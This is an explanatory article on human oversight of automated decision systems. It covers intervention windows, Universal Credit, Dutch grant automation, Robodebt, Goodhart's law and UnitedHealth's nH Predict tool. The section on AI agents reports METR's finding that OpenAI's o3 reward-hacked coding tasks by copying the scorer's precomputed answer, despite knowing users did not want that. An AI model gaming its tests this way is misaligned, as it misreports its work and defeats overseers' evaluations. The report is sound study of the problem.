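# Invisible human oversight in automated decision systems and the design of recoverable systems

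## What human oversight is and where it acts

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, money, machines or data. Such systems calculate welfare payments, screen loan applications, reorder stock and steer cars. Human oversight is the work of people who are positioned and prepared to notice and correct a system's errors.

Authorities and researchers define the scope of human oversight differently. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, focuses on the period before an output takes effect, when an operator can still intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes slower work, such as that of developers who study a diagnostic tool's results over many patients and then retrain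 it. The broader definition is more useful because some errors can be found only by looking across hundreds of cases.

### The path of one decision

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people with little or no income, is a good place to see where people can act. A payment passes through five stages:

data → rule or score → decision → action → appeal

The data are mostly wages, which employers report. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, recalculates each payment monthly. A person can already intervene at this stage. According to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes guidance on tax and benefits, DWP officials must determine the earnings figure themselves if a wage report looks wrong or never arrives, and they may ask the claimant for evidence.

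The part of Universal Credit that adjusts payments for earnings is a rule-based system, one that applies conditions and formulas its designers wrote in advance. Under the government's guidance, *Universal Credit*, each £1 of earnings lowers the payment by 55p. Claimants who have a child, or a health condition that limits their work, can earn a fixed allowance before the reduction starts: £427 a month if they get help with housing costs, £710 if they do not. A parent with housing help who earns £827 is £400 over the allowance and loses £220. People used their judgment when they chose these rates, but the official handling the claim has no discretion over the 55p, meaning no freedom to decide how or whether the rule applies.

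A new Universal Credit claimant who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, which it learned from the outcomes of past requests. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, and could not check them all by hand without slowing every claimant down. The model is an optimizing system, one that selects whatever scores best on a stated or learned objective, and here it selects the riskiest requests for a check. Its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. DWP's goal is to stop fraud, but the score measures how closely a request resembles earlier ones that had bad outcomes.

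Many systems combine the two kinds. In Universal Credit, a written formula sets the monthly amount and a learned score determines who is checked more closely.

An official reviews the evidence for each high-scoring request and approves or declines it. DWP does not tell the official the score or that the model picked the case, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. The department describes this as "always a human intervention and decision", which is true of the requests the model flags. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's companion fairness assessment, compares these with requests that go through automatically, and reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that an official then approves. Because some requests go through automatically, an official sees a fraudulent request with a low score only if it is in the random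 sample or another fraud control catches it.

The next stage is the action, when DWP either pays or does not. An official can simply decline before payment, but once the money has been paid, the department has to recover it from the claimant as a debt.

The last stage is appeal. A claimant has one month to ask DWP to look at the decision again, which is called "mandatory reconsideration". The claimant can then take the case to an independent tribunal. The official guidance *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* explains that a judge there hears both sides. LITRG's *Challenging a universal credit decision* warns that when the rule-based calculation changes the amount only because income changed, DWP may not have made a new formal decision that month. The claimant may first have to ask for one before appealing.

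### Case review, supervision and the setting of goals

The official who checks an advance is doing case review, in which a person examines or approves a single decision before it takes effect. Engineers often call this having a "human in the loop". In supervision, or "human on the loop", a person watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when needed, as when an operator follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. People also set goals by choosing the rule, the objective and the limits within which the system will run, and they can revise these later. For example, DWP's fairness assessment found that the model flagged some age groups more often although those flags were less often right, a fault that no single case would have revealed, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

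How people intervene depends on the kind of system. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) contrasts continuous control with decisions about individual cases. The driver of a self-parking car can pause it while a group of children passes, take the wheel for a while, or tell it to turn further from a tree just this once. Someone who oversees stock orders can reject an order or change its quantity. These interventions are temporary, and the system then carries on as before. Changing the system permanently is reconfiguration, and Herrmann thinks people who intervene repeatedly should reconfigure or replace the system instead.

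Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that describing a person as "in" or "on" the loop obscures the causal difference that matters, which is whether the system can produce a decision without that person. If it cannot, the person is a necessary link, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If it can, the person is there to correct it, like a switch. Their best example compares two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. An operator who has fallen asleep therefore stops everything at level five and lets everything through at level six.

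They go further and conclude from this that oversight proper belongs to the person who stands ready to make corrections. Somebody who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process and may click without thinking, so the fact that a decision requires their approval is not evidence that they judged it. The same person can hold both roles, but running a process conflicts with keeping a critical distance from it.

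The causal distinction is sound but needs careful handling. The DWP official is a gate for each flagged request, because no money moves until the official decides. Across all requests, the official fits neither definition, because some requests need a person and most do not. Baum and Laux accept that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, so the labels apply only after someone has divided the system into separate decisions. A gate can also provide oversight. An official who sees the evidence without the score, and who is free to refuse, is there to catch errors. Case review counts as human oversight when the reviewer is ready and able to say no, and experiments can test how often that is true.

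### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions a person must meet to do that. It is easiest to see why each condition matters when it is missing.

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the outcome. A worker beside a factory robot whose stop button is dead can only watch the accident.
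- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would help. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives the case of a person who can click approve or reject on an opaque recommendation and has nothing to judge it by.
- **Self-control** means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.
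- **Fitting intentions** are a real wish to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the override to push down applicants whom the system had ranked highly.

Sterz and colleagues note that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Therefore, if an organization appoints an overseer but gives that person no power or no information, it has someone to blame but has not made anyone morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control.

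The definition is deliberately vague. How much power or knowledge is "sufficient" varies with the setting, and effectiveness comes in degrees, so we cannot tell from the four conditions alone whether an arrangement is good enough. Time is easier to measure, and Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that defeat oversight. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning may not grasp what is wrong, and an override available for only a split second gives them almost no power to intervene.

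### The time test

The intervention window is the time between an error and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Oversight can work only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < intervention window

Deciding what to do counts as part of understanding.

Chemical engineers have used a version of this test for years. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe an operator who must "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" before a fault becomes a hazard. They estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm point and the equipment's design limit by how fast the reading is changing. For a compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C, a rise of 10 degrees a minute (an invented rate) would leave four minutes. Industry guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes. When Akintoye and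 Harrow simulated three faults in one distillation unit, the time available was much shorter than that in every case, so an alarm that relied on an operator's response could not count as protection against those faults.

The time an operator has to respond depends on the error, so the same alarm can be adequate for one fault but not another. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard* describes a pressure alarm that leaves an operator enough time to deal with a blocked outlet. If someone has left a bypass open on the fuel gas line, however, the vessel exceeds its pressure limit in under 60 seconds, which is too fast for the operator to respond.

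The length of the window also depends on what closes it. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents that operate phones, traces an unauthorized money transfer. There are grounds to block the agent from the sixth step onward, and the money leaves only at the ninth, when the agent presses "Confirm". The paper covers only prevention, so its window closes at "Confirm". If the bank can still recall the transfer, the window as defined above stays open longer.

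MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer website, reports the case of a claimant whose employer reported wages eight days late. The earnings fell into the wrong monthly period, and the claimant received no Universal Credit that month, a loss of around £600. A DWP minister told Parliament that the median reconsideration took 33 days in 2024/25 (Timms (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*). If the claimant notices the error after three days, needs another week to find the cause, and then waits 33 days for a reconsideration, the correction takes 43 days. The error has two windows for recovery. If the rent is due two weeks after the missed payment, the correction comes about a month too late and fails the test. The £600 itself passes, because the claimant only has to request the reconsideration within one month and can do so on about day eleven.

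The claimant was told that DWP knew both the date of payment and the date of the report, and that the system automatically used the report date. DWP therefore already had the evidence of the error. A check that compared the two dates before payday would have caught it almost immediately. LITRG notes that the rules now let officials move reported wages to a different period.

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h, about 13.9 metres a second, fails to react to an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop, so a supervisor has 1.9 seconds to start braking before the car has travelled 26 metres. If the supervisor takes 1 second to notice the problem, 0.7 to understand it and 0.5 to reach the brake, braking starts after 2.2 seconds and the car hits the obstacle. At 100 km/h, the car would need 55 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle even if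 the supervisor braked immediately. These figures are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would give a person much time to intervene.

Vehicle engineers deal with this by working out the response beforehand, which removes the middle term, the time someone needs to understand the fault. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time the fault takes to become dangerous. People can still adjust some automated functions in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which acts too fast for anyone to correct as it happens but has a sensitivity setting that a person can change beforehand.

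A recoverable system is one whose errors people or built-in safeguards can notice, stop and repair within the intervention window. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that once harmful outputs have spread into other systems, shutting off the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. Because the window differs from error to error, the same system can be recoverable for a late wage report but not for a missed rent payment. The term describes the software together with the people, procedures and legal deadlines around it.

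A system can pass the test and still be unfit for use. Software that went wrong every day would satisfy the inequality if staff corrected it each time. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign of faulty design, and advises against deploying such a system until its makers have dealt with the risks.

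## How written rules displace human judgment

A Universal Credit official cannot change the 55p rate but must still decide what a claimant earned when an employer's report looks wrong. Every written rule leaves some work like this, because someone has to establish the facts and decide whether the rule covers them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, give the example of Dutch student grants, where officials could subtract an expected parental contribution but first had to judge whether the parents counted as unwilling to pay. A definition of "unwilling" would settle some cases, but someone would still have to interpret it.

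In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky named the officials who do this work "street-level bureaucrats". They deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Staff shortages give them further choices to make. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, point out that a tax office would need far more people than it has to check every return fully, so its staff must choose which ones to examine.

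Workers sometimes exploit this dependence on their judgment. In a protest known as working to rule, staff do exactly what the written rules require and nothing more. This hurts an employer only if the daily work depends on things that no rule requires. Dutch grants officers, for example, used to telephone students to ask how they were getting on, ask deans about the students' progress, and estimate the incomes of small shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. If the officers had worked to rule, a shopkeeper's child might have waited indefinitely for a decision because the family had no income figure to submit.

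Some of the informal practices that stop during a work-to-rule are bad ones, such as cutting corners and skipping tedious checks, and part of the slowdown comes from doing those checks again. The protest therefore shows how far practice has moved from the written rules, but not which departures were wise. Software that automates the written rules will omit all the informal work, good and bad, unless its designers have found out about it and provided for it.

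### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis describe how large offices that make thousands of routine legal decisions moved this work to computers in three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases and computers at most keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through software that proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish, while staff maintain it, answer questions and deal with objections.

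The Dutch student grants office went through all three. Its officials originally judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to award. They knew most of their students, which helped some and harmed others. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes.

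The office began using computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Automating one step then forced it to standardize the step before. Printed templates required fixed categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn required the same data from everyone. A growing number of applicants added to the pressure to standardize. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. In Baum and Laux's terms they were gates, since no grant went out without them, but they exercised very little judgment.

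A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail. Form processors replaced the grants officers and typed in what students had written, and the computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person considered the case only if the student objected. From about 1996 the office reorganized again. Students increasingly entered their own data, the system took income figures from the tax authorities, and the form processors' jobs began to disappear too.

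Sometimes the law changes so that software can apply it. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a ticket, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The Netherlands then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras now record most of them, and a computer issues a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. When Bovens and Zouridis wrote, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine because of a missing sign.

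### Where the discretion goes

Someone still has to decide what a vague term means, and in a system-level bureaucracy a designer decides once for every applicant, before anyone applies. The designers of the Dutch grant software had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation. An official who misread those rules would have affected only their own applicants, but the software applied the designers' reading to every student the rules covered. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts have become policy makers, just as street-level officials were. Their choices attract less scrutiny because they look technical. For example, linking the grant system to the tax system creates pressure to use one definition of income for both, which can change who gets a grant without parliamentary debate.

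Coded discretion is also harder to correct. An official can soften a rule for one person, but Dedyaev (2026) observes in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that softening a coded rule requires redesigning the system. His starkest case is MiDAS, a Michigan system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. Officials activated it with a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

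Staff keep some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues note that officials in complicated areas of law can still influence a decision through the information they enter. They also cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that computers had hidden officials' discretion rather than moved it elsewhere. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and decide about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Civil servants handle the rest, including possible frauds and families with ties abroad. However, designers limit even this human judgment, because they write the criteria that determine which cases reach a person.

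### The case for rules

The cases of the student with the car and the girl who could sew are good arguments for automation. As Bovens and Zouridis remark, an expert system will not look out of the window to see how an applicant arrived. It applies the same conditions to everyone, and people can know them in advance if the agency publishes them. It is also fast enough to process millions of tax returns. Even the Royal Commission that condemned Australia's Robodebt scheme accepted that automation done well can make decisions more consistent, accurate and transparent (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*).

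There is some evidence that full automation produces better legal decisions than partial automation. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. The grants officer who only pressed buttons may therefore have made worse decisions than either a real assessor or a well-made program would have.

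Equal treatment helps people only if the rule suits their circumstances. A fixed fine is the same for drivers whether the sign they passed was clear or missing. Robodebt applied one formula to people with steady wages and people with irregular ones, and the result was wrong for a very large number of them.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover suspected overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for policy. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from her final report.

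Benefits depended on how much recipients earned each fortnight, which they reported themselves. For years, DHS had compared those reports with employers' pay figures from the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so a compliance officer investigated. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. The officer checked the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment details. DHS decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

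Officers could investigate only a small share of the mismatches. According to an internal email from November 2014 that appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), 260,000 customers had mismatches for a single financial year, and DHS could carry out about 30,000 reviews. DHS proposed automating the process to work through a backlog of 866,857 cases from three years. The government expected the package that included this measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

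The new process differed from the old in five ways:

| | Manual review | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office data | Prompted an investigation | Could establish a debt without confirmation from the employer or recipient |
| Burden of proof | The officer gathered evidence | The recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt, and possibly a 10% penalty |
| Averaging of income | Limited, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no acceptable alternative |
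| Staff | An officer handled each case | Recipients dealt with a website, with as little staff contact as possible |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years together, going back about five |

Averaging did most of the damage. Take a person who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then has no work for the other 13, during which they claim benefit. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the system spreads it evenly:

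A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

The person now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit, when they earned nothing. Suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (both rates are invented). The person correctly received A$600. They should have received A$200 according to the averaged figures, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10% penalty brings the demand to A$5,720. Averaging also understates the person's income in the 13 fortnights they worked, but they claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

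The same calculation gives the right answer if the employer states when the person worked. A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight, and no income appears in the fortnights on benefit. The system used the employer's dates, but employers only had to specify the financial year. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains on the website Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. DHS had some warning of the effect, since its analysis of the backlog in December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

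In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of people who were sent notices contacted DHS. In September 2016, DHS nevertheless expanded the system from a limited release of around 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, about as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. At the pilots' response rate, some 12,000 people a week would not reply, and the system would average their income. Many had moved house or no longer checked their online accounts. Others logged on and confirmed their employer's figure because it was correct for the year, but were not warned that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

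News reports over that Christmas described plainly wrong debts, debt collectors who called before any notice had arrived, and a young man's suicide. DHS paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the system met legal requirements. Two court cases in 2019 finally changed the government's position. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and on 19 November the responsible minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

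The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that included A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The victims should receive their compensation before the end of 2026, according to the timetable in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

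### What the software caused and what officials caused

Averaging income was unlawful whether staff or a computer did it, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. DSS policy staff warned in November 2014 that the method "does not accord with legislation", and they could not see how anyone would defend the resulting debts in court. Robodebt began in July 2015 with a manual program, according to *Part A*, a summary by the Australian Public Service Commission. A year before the online system existed, staff were already using tax office figures to raise debts against people who did not reply. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) calls the harms "entirely predictable" because the algorithm was so simple.

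The software greatly increased the number of wrong debts and removed the person best placed to catch them. Murray and colleagues quote the Royal Commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". In the example above, an officer who asked the employer for pay dates would have learned that the person worked for half the year. Ordinary software faults also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because the system failed to match an employer's name.

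The way DHS officials justified the automation shows how a rule can lose its meaning when someone codes it. Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a full investigation had not produced enough information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the scheme's developers saw no difference in principle between this and automatic averaging for people who did not respond, and so believed they needed no new law. Information was missing in both cases, but under Robodebt this was often because nobody had looked for it.

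The policy is hard to separate completely from the automation because the expected savings depended on both. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, agreed in evidence that the costings assumed automatic averaging and that costs would rise very significantly without it. DHS could have applied the same unlawful method by hand, but probably not to 866,857 cases at a price the government would have accepted.

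Concealment explains much of how the scheme began and why it lasted as long as it did. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. It did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the social services minister in 2015 and later became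 prime minister.

The two inquiries disagree about how much of this was deliberate. Holmes thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in the 2015 proposal believed the scheme no longer used averaging or no longer needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission gives more weight to ignorance of social security law, a rushed timetable and a senior manager whom subordinates feared to contradict. It also reports that one DSS official thought the original idea laughable and another found it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told DHS.

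Holmes considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, but it continued for almost three more years. The pause that January shows that DHS could stop the system, so the software does not explain the delay, though its rigidity made the delay more harmful. The system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Compliance officers who doubted averaging could have investigated further before raising a debt, whereas the software kept averaging until someone in authority decided to change the rule.

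### How far exceptions help

The usual remedy for a rigid rule is a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from the rule when applying it would be plainly unjust. Bovens and Zouridis recommend such clauses, along with a guarantee that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request. This would work well for the driver who passed a spot where a road sign was missing, because the rule is sound, the exception is rare, and the driver has good reason to complain.

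Exceptions work less well when people have to request them themselves. Robodebt let recipients correct the income figure, but most of those in the pilots never made contact. Those who did respond needed payslips up to about five years old, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS had also left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online.

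The official who hears the request must also have the power to grant it. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of decisions by some newer Australian systems can only order another automated assessment. If so, a person whose circumstances the rules do not cover could win a review and get the same answer again. Giving the official power to grant requests brings back some risk of favouritism, since an official who can make an exception for a missing road sign can also make one for a friend. Written reasons and checks by a colleague would reduce that risk but make decisions somewhat slower.

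A hardship clause cannot repair a rule that is wrong for a large share of the people it covers. Some Robodebt recipients did appeal, and tribunal members set their debts aside because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases and carried on averaging everyone else's income. Client panels, another of Bovens and Zouridis's proposals, are more promising because they can use repeated complaints to change the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs a new program, and that government publish the rules in its automated systems so that independent experts can examine them. A compliance officer who had spent years telephoning employers could have pointed out the averaging error before DHS sent any notices. The Royal Commission also recommended a proportionate response to hardship in debt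 recovery. This is a sensible protection for people who owe money, but on its own it would have given the worker in the example more time to pay A$5,720 that they did not owe.

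## How optimizing systems displace human judgment

Someone wrote the averaging formula in Robodebt, and anyone who read it could have worked out whom it would harm. Most decisions of an optimizing system do not follow from a written rule like that one. Its designers choose an objective and supply data, and much of the human judgment moves into those choices.

### From a goal to a decision

A hypothetical system helps a health insurer decide how many days of care to pay for when an elderly patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility. Without it, a nurse or doctor would examine the patient and judge when they could safely go home. The system breaks that judgment into six steps, which different people control.

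| Step | In the example | Judgment it replaces | Who judges now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Pay for the care each patient needs | Weighing recovery, safety and cost for this patient | Managers, once for all patients |
| Pick a proxy | The length of past patients' stays | Deciding what this patient "needs" | Whoever picks the label, meaning the outcome the system learns to predict |
| Fit or search | Find the formula that best predicts past stays | Deciding which facts matter | Engineers who choose the data and the penalty for errors |
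| Rank | Sort patients by how close they are to the predicted end | Deciding whom to look at first | Whoever sets the threshold for a review |
| Act | Continue or stop paying | Deciding whether this patient is ready | Staff, within whatever freedom managers leave them |
| Learn from results | Add finished stays to the data | Noticing one's own mistakes | Whoever decides which outcomes count |

Much of the trouble starts when a system predicts a proxy for what patients need. Past stays ended partly because patients recovered, and partly because the money ran out or a relative could take them in. A system that learns from those stays learns the effects of all these causes together. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case. US health systems picked patients for extra care with the help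 of a score that predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the score ranked Black patients as needing less help.

Fitting the model involves choosing how to weigh overestimates against underestimates, a choice that is easy to overlook. A common method treats an estimate that is five days too short as just as bad as one that is five days too long. That may suit the insurer's budget, but a patient who cannot yet climb the stairs at home would weigh the two errors very differently. An engineer makes this trade-off once, perhaps by accepting a software package's default setting, rather than case by case as a nurse does.

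Engineers also decide which facts the system can take into account. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever a model leaves out "does not appear at all", not even as a wider margin of error. If the data have no field for a broken lift in the patient's building, the system will estimate a 16-day stay with the same confidence whether the lift works or not. A nurse who hears about the lift can change the plan if she is free to do so.

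The last step can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the insurer stops paying on day 16 and the patient goes home too early. The database records another 16-day stay, which makes the prediction look accurate and nudges the next version of the model towards predicting short stays. Someone has to decide to record what happened afterwards, such as a fall or a return to hospital.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The usual version today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

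A small calculation shows how this can happen even when nobody cheats. Let V be the true value of a case, for example how much a patient would gain from extra care. The system sees only a proxy P, which includes an error E:

P = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), with mean zero and equal variance. V and E then behave identically, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

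expected V, given P = P/2

A case that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, and a case that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so the gap grows from 1 to 2. The gap widens as the system selects more strictly, because an extreme score is likely to come partly from an extreme error. A noisier proxy also widens it. The expected value is P multiplied by the variance of V and divided by the sum of the variances of V and the error. If the error has three times the variance of V, the expected value is only a quarter of the score.

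Selecting cases by score still helps here, since a case worth 2 on average is better than a case worth 1. The harm comes when someone takes the score at face value, for example by promising savings based on it. Halving every score would correct the forecast but leave the ranking unchanged.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, under which it does harm. They prove that which version holds depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a system scores 10,000 cases exactly right, except that typing errors add 100 points to ten of them at random, and the true values follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. If the system picks the top 1,000 cases, it gets the ten faulty ones and 990 very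 good ones, with an average true value of about 1.7. If it picks only the top ten, it gets just the faulty ones, and their expected average is zero, no better than picking at random. If typing errors were more common in the files of low-value cases, the top ten would be worse than a random pick.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide failures of this kind into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The calculation above is the *regressional* type, where the proxy and the goal differ. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a coach who picks basketball players on height alone. In the *extremal* type, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at the far end of the scale. Height helps in basketball, but someone who is extremely tall because of a hormonal illness may struggle to run.

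The *causal* type arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a system that learns to score written answers. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the system may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the *adversarial* type, somebody games the proxy, as when a player lies about his height. The four types need different remedies. More accurate measurement helps with the regressional type but does little about a player who has a reason to lie, because he can adapt to the new measurement too.

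### AI agents that meet the goal and miss the point

The software itself can also game a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak, but plausible for later ones. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, reports that it happened in programming tasks given to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own. METR had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write fast code. In one run, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out and returned that instead of calculating it.

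METR found this kind of cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks and in fewer than 1% on a broader set. It suspected that the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this behaviour, the model answered no. A clearer explanation of the purpose might have changed little, because o3 could already describe the purpose correctly and still cheated to raise its score.

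A human programmer asked to speed up a calculation would know without being told that copying the answer does not count. An optimizing agent does not apply that ordinary judgment, so whoever designs the scoring program has to foresee this shortcut and every other, and the agent has many attempts to find one they missed.

### Predicting how long a patient needs care

In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter, a critic of health insurers, in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, over a tool called nH Predict.

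The patients had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, manages such patients' care after they leave hospital. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), its tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a report that projected 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

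The two sides disagree about how much freedom staff had to depart from such an estimate. The complaint, which draws on reporting by the news site STAT, alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. On a single stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an employee's whole caseload, it would leave more room because a long stay could offset a short one, but an employee who extended one person's stay would still have a reason to shorten another's.

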